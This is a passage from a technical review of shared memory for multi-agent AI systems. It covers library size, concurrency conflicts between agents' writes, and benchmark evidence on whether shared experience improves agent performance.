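The added conversations were irrelevant only in that they didn't contain the answer. Some were about similar subjects, so even this careful design doesn't fully separate the effect of a larger store from the effect of similar entries.

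### The loss from 202 skills

In a much-cited experiment on "skill shadowing", Song and Wei found a loss of 21 percentage points when a skill library grew to 202 skills. Shuyang Zhang (2026) examines the experiment in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills.

Song and Wei started with SkillsBench tasks and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept only the 38 combinations of task and model in which every skill written for the task had raised the success rate by at least 4 points. They then expanded each task's small set of helpful skills to 52, 102 and 202 skills.

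The figure therefore doesn't show the typical loss as a store grows, because it comes from the cases with the most to lose. Chance may also have exaggerated the loss. A useless skill could look helpful because the agent got lucky in a few runs. If those runs also served as the baseline, later runs would show a loss even if the extra skills had done nothing. As Zhang points out, the paper doesn't say whether the runs used to select the cases were separate from those used to measure the loss.

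Song and Wei attributed 14 of the 21 points to changes in which skills the agent used, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 26. They attributed the other 7 to the agent doing worse with the skills it did use, but the interval for this effect was −13 to 25, so it may not exist. This supports the idea that large libraries hurt performance mainly by making selection harder, though it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from lookalikes.

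### Size or similarity

When agents read a list of entries, its length alone does some harm, since they opened fewer skills even when the extra ones were random. When they search instead, most of the increase in errors seems to come from entries that resemble each other, and better ways of distinguishing those entries greatly reduce the errors. Agents have to search any store with thousands of entries, so similarity is probably the larger problem in the long run.

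Growth can also help, because new entries cover new problems. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), scores rose with library size in every type of work tested. The first 200 skills added between 3.1 and 14.2 points, while going from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8. These libraries had balanced categories, so the researchers weren't adding the same lesson repeatedly.

Carefully maintained libraries may have few entries that are easily confused. *Scientific Agent Skills* compared the wording of its 164 skill descriptions on a scale where 0 means no shared words and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. The typical skill scored 0.15 against its closest match, and the most similar pair, two chemistry toolkits, scored 0.40. Shared wording is only a rough measure of similarity, because two notes can give the same advice in different words. In 33 cases, the writers tried to prevent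 confusion by naming another skill in the description, and a company's agents could do the same.

People put together most of the libraries in these experiments, and none of the experiments shows what happens when many agents fill one store. Agents at one company meet the same problems, so without merging, the number of lookalikes would grow with the number of agents, fastest around the most common problems. A rare discovery like the time-zone entry is most at risk of being missed when it concerns a common symptom.

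An experiment could separate the effect of a store's size from that of similar entries by varying each independently. It would run the same tasks with libraries of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 entries, including zero, one, four or sixteen lookalikes for each right entry, and fill the rest of each library with unrelated entries. *SkillCoach* (2026), which tests selection with up to 50,000 real skills, offers a useful measure of the size at which selection starts to fail. This is the first size at which selection quality drops by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and doesn't recover in larger libraries. If quality never dropped that far without lookalikes but did so in small libraries with four of them, similarity would be the cause, and merging duplicates would let a store keep growing. If the drop came at about the same size either way, a company would do better to split its store into smaller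 ones.

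## Whether conflicting writes by many agents can be reconciled

Agents that share a store can change the same entry at the same moment, or write two entries that contradict each other. Database designers solved the first problem decades ago, and much of the recent work on agents adapts their solutions. The second problem is harder because software can save both entries correctly and still leave the next agent with conflicting advice.

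### How one agent erases another's update

A timeline shows how the release checklist at the company with a dozen coding agents lost its backup step.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Checklist in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads version 1 | | Version 1: run the tests |
| 9:01 | Thinks | Reads version 1 | Version 1: run the tests |
| 9:02 | Saves its edit | Thinks | Version 2: run the tests, back up the database |
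| 9:04 | | Saves its edit | Version 3: run the tests, warn the support team |

If the two agents had worked one after the other, the checklist would have all three steps.

People who share files lose work in this way too, but agents leave more time for it to happen. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, point out that a tool reads or writes in milliseconds, while a model may think for seconds or minutes in between. Suppose each of the other eleven agents saves a change to the checklist about once an hour, at random times. The chance that at least one of them does so while agent B is working on its edit is

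1 − e^(−11t)

where t is agent B's working time in hours. For a program that takes 5 milliseconds, the chance is about 1 in 65,000. For an agent that takes two minutes, it is 31 percent.

### Four remedies from databases

| Method | How it works | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last write wins | The newest save replaces the entry | Every agent ends up with the same text | Earlier edits vanish without warning |
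| Lock | An agent reserves the entry before reading it, and the others wait | Nobody else changes the entry in the meantime | The others may wait for minutes |
| Version check with retry | The store rejects a save if the entry has changed since the agent read it, and the agent tries again | No silent overwrites | An agent may have to redo its work many times |
| CRDT | Software merges all the edits automatically | Every copy ends up identical, with all the insertions | The merged text may make no sense |

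A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) gives each inserted character its own identifier and orders the characters by a fixed rule, so the result is the same whichever edit arrives first. Like a version check, a CRDT would have kept the backup step.

Locks and retries add little overhead to a database but a lot to a group of agents. *CoAgent* compared methods on ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same resources. Agents with no coordination passed only 13 percent of trials. Agents that used locks were 1.04 times as fast as agents that took turns, and they often deadlocked, with each waiting for something another had reserved. Agents that checked versions and restarted fully after each conflict used 1.83 times as many tokens as agents that took turns, and were slower.

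CoAgent's method notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then judges whether the change matters and, if it does, redoes only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, and came within 5 percent of the accuracy. In 5 percent of trials, an inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered.

These tests probably make version checks look worse than they would be in a memory store, because an agent can rewrite a one-line note much faster than it can repeat a whole task. An entry that every agent edits is an exception. When 16 agents wrote to one item in *S-Bus*, the software rejected 85.6 percent of attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent has a 54 percent chance of saving its edit within five tries and needs about 20 tries for a 95 percent chance. Many short entries therefore cause fewer collisions than one long document.

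### Conflicts between different entries

An agent can also make a mistake by relying on an entry that another agent is changing, even if the two never write to the same entry. *CoAgent* recorded an example on a live cluster, a group of machines that run software together. After a faulty update left three services on a bad version, one agent listed them and set out to repair them. About four seconds later, a second agent read the version of one service, which had not yet been repaired, and created a trial copy with the same version. The first agent then repaired the three services but missed the copy, which had not existed when it made its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release.

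In databases, the result of concurrent tasks counts as correct if running them one at a time, in some order, could have produced it. If the repair had come first, the trial copy would have had the good version, and if the copy had come first, the repairing agent would have found and fixed all four bad services. The actual result matches neither order. The same thing could happen in a memory store if one agent wrote advice about testing based on an entry about the build tool while another agent was updating that entry.

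S-Bus guards against this by logging the version of every item an agent reads. When the agent saves something, S-Bus checks whether any of those items have changed. In one example, an agent switches a shared description of the database from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are writing a script and some tests for PostgreSQL. S-Bus rejects their work, so they read the new description and start again.

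In one test of S-Bus, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one part and reading all four. Without a check for outdated reads, 590 of 639 saves relied on a version that had since changed. With the check, S-Bus accepted no such saves. The test made conflicts almost unavoidable, and it didn't measure whether the designs that relied on old versions were any worse. In a separate set of 600 trials, in which each agent again wrote to its own item, a model judged every final result coherent, with or without the check, so relying on an old version often does no harm.

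The log also covers only what agents read through S-Bus. An agent that learns about the database from another agent's message leaves no record of having read the description. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found that a common type of version check can also miss problems when an agent reads without writing, because the check runs only on writes. In three failures, one agent read a support ticket and passed the case on before another agent revised the ticket. The paper recommends locking an item before reading it when a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate.

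### Why a perfect merge can leave a contradiction

Suppose one agent changes a design note to say "use PostgreSQL" while another changes it to "use DynamoDB", a different kind of database. *S-Bus* uses this example to explain the limits of CRDTs. Merging can preserve every character of both edits, but no version of the note can satisfy both instructions. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues say that treating eventual agreement between copies as enough "conflates convergence with semantic correctness".

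*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested automatic merging on six small web programs, including a tic-tac-toe game and a dashboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents built each program 50 times in sequence and 50 times in parallel, with up to five agents writing at once. None of the 600 runs had a failed merge, but a CRDT (conflict-free replicated data type) guarantees this by design, and half the runs were sequential. Parallel work was 21 percent faster on one program but 39 percent slower on another.

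The merged code still contained semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same variable. Pugachev inspected 60 runs by hand and put the rate at about 5 to 10 percent, but also gave figures of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. These can't all be shares of the same runs, because the overall rate would then have to be between 20 and 80 percent. The 20 and 80 percent may instead describe how the conflicts were split between simple and complex tasks. For example, if five of the 60 runs had conflicts, one could have been on a simple task and four on complex ones. Pugachev doesn't define the figures and calls the measurement preliminary, so the sample shows that such conflicts happen but not how often.

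Programmers have tools that find many of these conflicts. CodeCRDT passes error reports from the programming language's type checker to another agent, which fixes the problem or flags it for review. But no such tool would detect that a memory store contains both "Always commit generated files" and "Never commit generated files".

Agents can also avoid some conflicts by coordinating before they write. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents to build a financial ledger, and a model scored the results from 0 to 1.

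| Who did the work | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two agents with separate copies, combined at the end | 0.456 |
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace with a CRDT | 0.575 |
| The same, with tools and instructions for claiming files and exchanging messages | 0.669 |

Two agents with separate copies did worse than one agent alone, because the later version of the main program file silently replaced the earlier one. The gap between the last two rows is less certain because it is based on only 25 runs. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from another coding system, in which agents scored 63.3 percent with separate workspaces and a check before merging, and 55.5 percent without separate workspaces, compared with 57.2 percent for a single agent.

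### When saving more writes makes an entry worse

Version checks can even make contradictions more common. In another S-Bus test, four agents competed to write to a single entry about an investment portfolio, a patient's record or the design of a software interface. About 53 percent of writes succeeded with version checks, compared with 25 percent under last write wins. But a model judged the final entry contradictory in all 90 trials with version checks and in 85.6 percent of the trials with last write wins. The researcher hadn't compared the model's ratings with people's, but the result makes sense because each successful retry added another agent's opinion, which could conflict with those already there. An entry might, for example, set the share of stocks at 65 percent and then at 60 percent.

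A model could instead read both versions and merge them. *S-Bus* compared this with version checks on 45 pairs of conflicting edits, using GPT-4o-mini. Version checks caught all 45 conflicts, and every retry succeeded, in a median time of 2.4 seconds. Merging with the model took 4.4 seconds. When the model merged the same pair twice, the two results usually had quite different wording. In two-thirds of cases, the words they shared made up less than 60 percent of all the words they used.

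This shows that merging with a model is unpredictable, though differently worded texts can give the same advice. The comparison also didn't measure which method kept the right claim. A successful retry shows only that the store accepted the edit, and the agent may have replaced another agent's correct claim.

### LatticeMind

Other designs save both claims and mark them as conflicting. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each entry one of four statuses. A new entry starts as "proposed". It becomes "confirmed" if the system accepts it, "contested" if it conflicts with another claim and hasn't won, or "superseded" if a later entry has replaced it. Superseded entries stay in the record but can't become current again.

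Suppose a store contains a company's old policy for approving changes, and three agents add to it:

1. Agent A reads the official policy document and writes that approvals now follow a new path.
2. Agent B reads an outdated note and writes that the old path is still in use.
3. Agent C proposes to release an update on Tuesday from 3 to 4, which overlaps with a release that the team has already accepted.

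All three entries start as "proposed". For the first two, LatticeMind compares the strength of their sources. The official document is stronger evidence than the note, so LatticeMind marks agent A's entry "confirmed", agent B's "contested", and the earlier policy "superseded". A simple program catches the overlap on Tuesday by comparing start and end times. Neither release plan is false, so LatticeMind keeps both visible and prompts the agents to plan again. The next agent to look up the policy gets the new path and can see that someone disagreed.

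LatticeMind uses a points system to settle conflicts between facts about software. A change to the code gets 60 points, an observed setting 45, a person's note 12 and an observation marked as stale 4. A link to a recorded code change adds 40. The entry with the higher score wins, the newer entry wins a tie, and a model decides only if both tests fail. Because the score measures the type of evidence, a mistaken conclusion from a code change outscores a correct note.

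LatticeMind compares two of these facts only if they concern the same part of the software, the same property, the same branch and the same environment, such as testing or live use. This could prevent the dispute over generated files if each rule names its project, because LatticeMind would then never compare them. If neither does, both might score 100, and LatticeMind would choose the newer rule even though each is right in its own project.

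Zhou and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark in which sources disagree. Three agents each read one source, with no label showing which was reliable. LatticeMind answered 97 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent for a majority vote and 63 percent for a single agent that read all three sources. On 50 of these questions, removing the program that detects conflicts lowered accuracy from 96 to 84 percent, and removing the model that resolves them lowered it to 82 percent.

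These gains are large, but each question stood alone, so the test shows how well LatticeMind chooses between sources but not whether a store stays consistent over months. Tests on project histories were closer to a real store. On simulated histories full of stale notes, LatticeMind scored 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a regularly updated summary. On histories from a real code repository, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a summary written in one pass. Its points system worked better than its extraction of facts from the text.

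### StateFuse

Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, separate storing claims from choosing between them. Their store never overwrites anything. If O₁ and O₂ are the records that two agents have built up, merging them is simply

merge(O₁, O₂) = O₁ ∪ O₂

which keeps every record from either side once. Suppose one agent records a project deadline of March 25 and another records March 26. A project can have only one deadline, so StateFuse presents the two dates as a conflict. An agent may choose one for its current task, leave the question open or withdraw a date that it knows to be wrong, but its choice doesn't delete anything from the shared record.

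An agent can withdraw a single record or every record that makes the same claim, including copies that arrive later. The second option would keep a deleted error from returning if another agent recorded it again. But if the deadline later moved back to March 25, the store as described would reject that date even though it was now correct.

On 282 questions about conflicting facts, StateFuse and last-write-wins both scored 97.5 percent, even though StateFuse showed the agent every conflict and last-write-wins showed none. They tied because the correct answer was usually the latest fact. When StateFuse declined to answer in close cases, its accuracy fell to 64.9 percent, because it withheld about 93 answers and avoided only one mistake.

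In a second test, agents could verify some information before acting. They succeeded in all 50 tasks when they saw the conflicts and could decline to choose, in 80 percent when they saw the conflicts but had to choose, and in 60 percent when they had only one surviving claim. The tasks were artificial, and a plain list of the competing values worked as well as StateFuse's more elaborate records. The two tests suggest that keeping a conflict visible is useful mainly when someone can find out which claim is right.

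### The missing definition of consistency

Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, argue that researchers lack a formal definition of consistency for agent memory. Processors that share memory follow precise rules about when and in what order one processor's writes become visible to the others. Engineers can use these rules to prove a design is correct. Yu and colleagues think agents need similar rules for writing, plus rules for what to do when they read entries that are outdated or contradict each other. They say no existing framework can detect or classify consistency violations in practice.

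Their claim is too strong for the first kind of rule. *CoAgent* uses the established database standard, which requires a result to match what some one-at-a-time order would produce. *S-Bus* gives a proof of a weaker property, machine-checked apart from one basic assumption. But neither standard covers what the writes mean, so the two rules about generated files could have entered the store one at a time and passed every version check.

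The history of *S-Bus* shows why it is hard to define conflicts in a way that accounts for what entries mean. Earlier drafts defined a harmful conflict as one that left the store outside every valid route to the agents' goal. Reviewers called this circular because nobody could determine which routes were valid. The paper now defines conflicts only by who read and wrote which version. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* treats contradiction as a question of which entry is current. This can resolve a contradiction caused by a changed test command, but not one between two rules that are both current.

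Companies are already releasing shared memory without settling this question. In August 2026, Tencent launched a test version of Team Memory, which lets a team's agents share conversation histories, skills, documents and a map of the team's code. According to Kerner, Tencent's documentation covers who owns each item, who may read it and which version is valid. New items are private until someone shares them. But the documentation describes no way to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or to settle a disagreement between two agents' memories.

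Within hours, one user asked "whose memory wins" when two agents have written contradictory facts about the same part of a program, and another asked about correction and expiry. Version numbers don't resolve such a contradiction, because each fact can be the latest version of its own entry.

### Which conflicts a rule can settle

| Conflict | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Two additions | A backup step and a warning to the support team | Keep both |
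| Two claims to one job | Two agents both offer to fix the login test | Any rule that picks one agent |
| An old and a new observation | The test command before and after a change of build tool | The date of the observation |
| Two rules from different places | Whether to commit generated files | The project's name in each rule |
| Two explanations | A login failure blamed on the time zone or on a slow server | An experiment |
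| Two decisions | Investing 60 or 65 percent in stocks | Someone with the authority to decide |

A rule can settle the first four if the entries include the right information. The rule "last write wins" is enough when two agents claim the same job, because either can do it. In CodeCRDT, an agent writes its name beside a job, waits 50 milliseconds and starts if its name is still there. But 5 percent of updates took more than 200 milliseconds to reach the other agents, so two agents could both start the same job.

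When an old observation conflicts with a new one, the store needs a record of when each agent saw the fact, not when it saved the entry. Suppose one agent reads the old test command at 9:00 and saves it at 9:05, while another reads the new command at 9:02 and saves it at 9:03. A last-write-wins rule would keep the old command because it was saved later.

When two entries explain the same event differently, the store may not contain the evidence to choose between them. If one entry blames the time zone and another blames a slow server, and both cite the same failed login, an agent has to change one setting and try again. Conflicting decisions can't be settled this way, because no experiment can show how much of their portfolio a client wants in stocks. A store that keeps the latest figure may keep one from an agent that had no right to choose it.

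Researchers could test this division with a few hundred pairs of conflicting entries of the first five kinds, all with known right outcomes. One group of agents would have only the store, and another could also run experiments. Both groups should do about equally well on the first four kinds. On the fifth kind, explanations with equally good evidence, agents with only the store should be right about half the time, however capable their model, and agents that can experiment should do much better.

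The researchers should also let many agents fill a store through ordinary work and count how often each kind of conflict appears. If most conflicts are additions, changed facts and rules that don't name their project, a company could reconcile nearly all of them with better records and a few simple rules. If many are competing explanations, its agents will have to spend time testing what others have written.

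## Whether gains keep growing as more agents share experience

An agent that joins a company with a good shared memory may save weeks of trial and error. This alone doesn't mean that experience compounds, because the agent might have learned the same things by itself a month later. Experience compounds if each added contributor or month of work raises performance on new tasks by more than an agent's own memory would.

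Let P(n, t) be the share of new tasks that an agent completes when n agents, including itself, have written to its store for t months. The gain from sharing is

G(n, t) = P(n, t) − P(1, t)

where P(1, t) is the score of an agent that has only its own notes. If experience compounds, G keeps growing as agents join and months pass. If G starts out positive and then shrinks toward zero, sharing has only given the agents a head start. A comparison with the no-memory baseline can't distinguish these cases, because an agent's own notes may also beat that baseline.

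A second comparison keeps total experience equal by setting ten agents working for one month against one agent working for ten months. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) reports a small test like this with ExpeL, the system that keeps a list of rules. Ten agents that shared their rules and successful episodes reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. Sharing made the agents learn ten times as fast but did not lead to a higher success rate. However, the ten agents answered the same 50 questions in different orders, so late in the run the shared store already held other agents' work on nearly every question.

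Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* comes closer to testing new tasks. Researchers at the data software company added labeled examples to the memory of an agent that answers questions about business databases. Its score on unseen questions rose from near zero to 70 percent, slightly higher than the score of an agent given instructions written by experts. In another test, a language model picked out helpful conversations from users' logs. The agent's score rose from 2.5 percent to over 50 percent, and after 62 records it had passed the 33 percent achieved with expert instructions. Databricks presents this as evidence that an agent with thousands of users can do better than an agent with one. But the results are plotted by number of records, not number of users, and one busy user could have supplied all 62.

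### What other users' experience adds

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that G requires. In its system, ShareMem, each user has an agent with its own lessons and a private list of the user's preferences. After an episode, a model updates that agent's lessons, then separately determines whether the changes should also alter a pool of lessons that all the agents can read. On a new task, an agent receives up to five lessons in total, chosen from its own and the shared pool. Agents in the comparison group also received up to five lessons, but only their own.

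The researchers used three benchmarks:

- In Mind2Web, an agent chooses the next action on recorded web pages. They divided the tasks among 20 simulated users.
- In VitaBench 2.0, an agent orders deliveries and books travel for 56 users whose preferences change over time.
- In MemoryCode, an agent writes code that has to follow instructions from earlier sessions. The test used three groups of 20 users.

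The table shows scores with an agent's own lessons, then with shared lessons as well.

| Model | Mind2Web (correct steps) | VitaBench 2.0 (completed tasks) | MemoryCode (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.06 → 47.16 | 26.93 → 29.10 | 66.41 → 69.32 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.17 → 47.96 | 22.57 → 25.03 | 78.37 → 78.53 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.67 → 43.13 | 18.33 → 19.67 | 56.24 → 57.63 |
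| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.29 → 47.64 | 21.88 → 23.13 | 68.07 → 69.01 |

Sharing improved scores in all twelve comparisons, by 2.35 to 4.10 points on Mind2Web, 1.25 to 2.46 on VitaBench and 0.16 to 2.91 on MemoryCode. An agent's own memory usually helped more than sharing did. On Mind2Web, private lessons raised the score by an average of 7.3 points compared with no memory, and shared lessons added another 3.2. On the other two benchmarks, most of the benefit of memory came from knowing the user's own preferences.

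Only the VitaBench agents started with no lessons and built them up during the main test. They learned only from tasks the benchmark's evaluator marked as fully successful. Their gain of one to two and a half points is therefore the best guide in this table to how much agents in real use might gain from sharing experience, provided they have a way to tell which tasks succeeded.

### When an agent already knows the website

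The design of the main Mind2Web test favored sharing. For each website, one user had all the training demonstrations and a different user had the test tasks, so an agent with private memory had no experience of the site it was tested on. Hu and colleagues then gave Qwen the same demonstrations and test tasks but divided them among the users in other ways.

| Test tasks for which the agent had its own experience of the website | Gain from sharing |
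|---|---|
| 0% | +4.10 points |
| 49.6% | +1.30 points |
| 98.8% | −0.13 points |

The shared pool drew on all 1,009 demonstrations, about twenty times the average user's 50. Sharing helped agents on sites they had no experience of, but it added nothing once they had some experience of a site themselves.

At the company with a dozen coding agents, the others' notes might help an agent new to the payments project a lot but barely help one that has worked on it for months. In that case, G would shrink as the agents gained experience, unless the work kept bringing unfamiliar problems. Rare problems are the most likely exception, since an agent working alone may never encounter them. Mind2Web has only 252 test tasks, too few to show much about such problems.

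### When agents learn from their own attempts

The demonstrations came from people who had completed the tasks correctly, but working agents mostly have to learn from each other's attempts. When Hu and colleagues replaced all the demonstrations with recorded attempts by agents without memory, including their mistakes, the score fell from 46.60 to 40.70 with shared lessons and from 41.92 to 40.39 with private lessons. The advantage of sharing therefore shrank from 4.68 points to 0.31.

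Hu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that private memory is more robust to bad evidence. Agents with private memory had lessons only from other websites, whereas the shared lessons usually came from the website in the task. Mistakes in these more relevant lessons could do more damage. The result is still discouraging for a company, because unreliable evidence did the most harm to the same lessons that made sharing worthwhile.

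A stricter test for admitting attempts to memory can recover part of the lead. In another experiment, agents began with empty memory stores and learned as they worked. An attempt entered a store only if a large enough share of its steps was correct.

| Correct steps required | Own lessons | Own and shared lessons | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.25 | 37.92 | +0.67 |
| 75% | 37.10 | 38.94 | +1.84 |
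| 90% | 36.22 | 38.97 | +2.75 |
| 99.9% | 34.69 | 37.75 | +3.06 |

The gain grew mostly because agents with private memory did worse. At the strictest setting, all the private stores together admitted an average of 23 attempts from about 7 websites, while the shared pool admitted 34 from 15. A group can be more selective about which experience it keeps because several agents supply it. But the best score here was only about two points above the 37 percent that Qwen reached without memory in the main test. The admission test also relied on the benchmark's correct answers.

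### Forty edited entries against 462 added ones

More experience can also make a store worse without maintenance. In ShareMem, a model can add, replace or remove lessons. Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with a version that could only add lessons, using Qwen on MemoryCode.

| Group of 20 users | Shared entries, with editing | Score | Shared entries, adding only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 69.34 | 462 | 62.74 |
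| Second | 17 | 66.94 | 467 | 65.70 |
| Third | 1 | 71.67 | 493 | 68.60 |

The larger pools were repetitive. When the researchers grouped entries by shared wording, the pools that only grew had seven to nine entries per group, compared with one or two in the edited pools. An agent receives only five lessons, so repeated lessons can crowd out useful ones.

This result doesn't directly contradict the finding by Zhang and colleagues that repeated rewriting corrupts lessons, because the added entries were lessons that a model had extracted, not the raw episodes that did best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues also put the whole memory in the prompt, where duplicates can't displace other entries, and updated their stores as many as 400 times, compared with about 100 times for each edited pool in ShareMem. In the ShareMem version that only added lessons, the model also wrote them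 without seeing the existing ones, so the comparison with the edited pools changed two things at once.

The third group had the highest score even though its shared pool ended with a single entry. Its agents were very unlikely to be drawing on the varied experience of 20 users. One general procedure may have been enough for this benchmark, or the agents' private lessons may explain most of their score.

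### When one user's preferences reach another

A store with more contributors also holds more preferences that apply to only one person. ShareMem's lessons list which preferences an agent should look up, such as how the user likes a drink, but don't include any user's choices. Hu and colleagues compared this with a version in which agents could also retrieve other users' preferences. That version labeled each of these with the user it came from and included an instruction not to copy them.

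Some agents followed other users' preferences instead of their own user's. One ordered a hot milk tea for a user whose memory listed a preference for extra ice, because another user had ordered the same drink hot. Another paid for a business-class flight that only a different user would have wanted. In MemoryCode, an agent had to write function names ending in "_y" but used "chx", another user's convention.

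A model checked the failed tasks in which agents had seen other users' preferences, looking for cases where the agents misused those preferences. A case counted only if three further judgments all confirmed it. Confirmed misuse appeared in 235 of 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, or about 3.4 percent of each. The rate reached 10.7 percent for Gemma on MemoryCode. The first check may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

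In this test, the software reserved at least seven of the ten results in each search for the current user's preferences. When it ranked everyone's preferences by similarity alone, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user on average, and scores fell. The problem would probably get worse with more users, since each person's preferences would make up a smaller share of the store. Separating procedures from preferences avoids this problem, and ShareMem had a higher average score than the version with open access for every model on both benchmarks.

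### Larger pools of coding experience

The best evidence that a larger pool helps is in *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested coding agents on six benchmarks, from short programming exercises to bugs in real repositories. For each benchmark, the memory store held only experience from the other five, so the agents couldn't look up the same task. These are GPT-5-mini's scores, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

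| What the store held | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3% |
| Commands and their results | 53.4% |
| Reusable workflows | 53.8% |
| Summaries of what worked or failed, and why | 54.6% |
| General insights | 56.0% |

Judging from the scores, the six benchmarks had about 490 tasks in total, so the best store helped the agent solve roughly 18 more. With general insights, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder 1.8.

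Raw records did worst here, although they did best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This is probably because the tasks differed. A record of one solved puzzle can help with a similar puzzle, but commands from one kind of project may fail in another. A model also wrote each insight once and never revised it.

Kim and colleagues then gave agents a random quarter, half or three-quarters of the pool. Average performance on three benchmarks rose with each increase in size. It also generally rose as the experience came from more domains, and was highest with nine. This fits the argument that a larger and more varied pool is more likely to hold something relevant.

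But the full pool was small, with only 431 entries. It scored 63.0 percent on the three benchmarks, while AgentKB, a store of 5,899 entries mostly from other kinds of reasoning task, scored 61.3 percent. The insights that helped were mainly good working habits, such as inspecting the code first and writing a quick test before submitting. Borrowed algorithms accounted for only 5.5 percent of the gains. There may be a limited number of such habits to learn, and once the store includes the advice to test every change, other agents add nothing by discovering it again.

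In some cases, the agent solved a task without memory and failed with it. Kim and colleagues found three main causes:

- The agent followed an entry that looked relevant but wasn't. In one case, it applied a routine for writing files in the language R to a C++ project.
- Advice about testing gave the agent false confidence, so it relied on superficial checks of its own and missed a requirement.
- The agent applied a good practice too rigidly and broke the rules of the new task.

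Some of these failures were probably due to chance, since agents also fail on reruns without any memory. But two of the three causes involve applying sound advice where it doesn't fit, and a larger pool drawn from more kinds of work creates more opportunities for this mistake. A model built this pool once from benchmark runs, so the experiment doesn't include a population of users or changes over time. It shows the effect of adding entries, which is only part of the effect of adding agents.

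### Larger teams

A company can also put more agents on the same task. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, studied teams that work together on one task after another and remember earlier tasks. They ran teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. The table shows the average quality of the finished work, out of 100.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
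|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 61.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 |

Only Qwen3-next-80B improved much, and teams of seven used five to seven times as many tokens as a single agent. Wu and colleagues focus on a broader measure that includes communication. On that measure, teams of seven outscored a single agent with every model, but scores didn't rise steadily with team size. Teams of five scored highest with Claude, and teams of three outscored teams of five with Qwen3-32B.

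However, the broader measure is a poor guide to learning. It averages the running average after each task, so with 16 tasks the first counts about 54 times as much as the last. A team starts its first task with an empty memory, and what it has learned by the last one barely affects the score. The researchers also didn't test teams of different sizes without memory, so the advantage of larger teams may come from working together rather than from shared experience.

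In another test by Wu and colleagues, which used Qwen3-32B on coding tasks, teams scored 49.4 on the broader measure when each agent had its own store, 48.6 when all agents shared one, and 48.0 with no memory. On code quality alone, teams with a shared store scored 46.8, compared with 49.2 without memory. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shared store did worse because agents retrieved lessons from other roles, so an agent writing code might get advice meant for one checking it. The differences are small and come from one model, but the explanation is plausible. Labeling each lesson in a shared store with the role it came from might preserve the benefit of private stores.

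### Skills from several users

Two systems use the experience of several users to improve a library of skills. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users over six rounds, called days. During the day, the users' agents worked with one shared set of skills. At night, a model read the episodes and proposed new or revised skills, and the system kept a proposal only if it did better than the current version in a test. All the agents used Qwen3-Max.

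| Kind of task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 30.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The early gains are believable. In creative work, for instance, agents had often failed before starting the task because files or folders weren't where they expected, and a skill that checked for this nearly doubled the score. But the gains stopped quickly, and no new or revised skill passed the test after the third night.

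Some of the later improvement may also be luck. The second rise in search and the entire rise in safety followed nights when no skill changed. The same skills scored higher when the system tested them again. Because the system carries the best result forward, the scores can never fall. Ma and colleagues also compare each day with the first day, not with a user who learned alone, so their results don't measure the gain from sharing. They describe the study as a small-scale test.

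*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did include agents that learned alone. Three agents, each serving a different user, worked through 20 families of tasks in eight rounds, with harder tasks in later rounds. After each round, each agent sent a server proposed changes to its skills but kept its episodes private. A model on the server then used all the proposals to update a separate library for each agent. Companies that refuse to share raw data might accept this arrangement, although a skill can still reveal how a company works.

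When all three agents used the same model, their average success rate was 45.8 percent, 8.4 points higher than the 37.4 percent for agents that learned alone. The average gain was 5.8 points with three different models, and 4.8 points when the software around the models differed too. Some results got worse, such as the model Kimi K2.5's success rate on auditing a distribution center, which fell from 75 to 50 percent.

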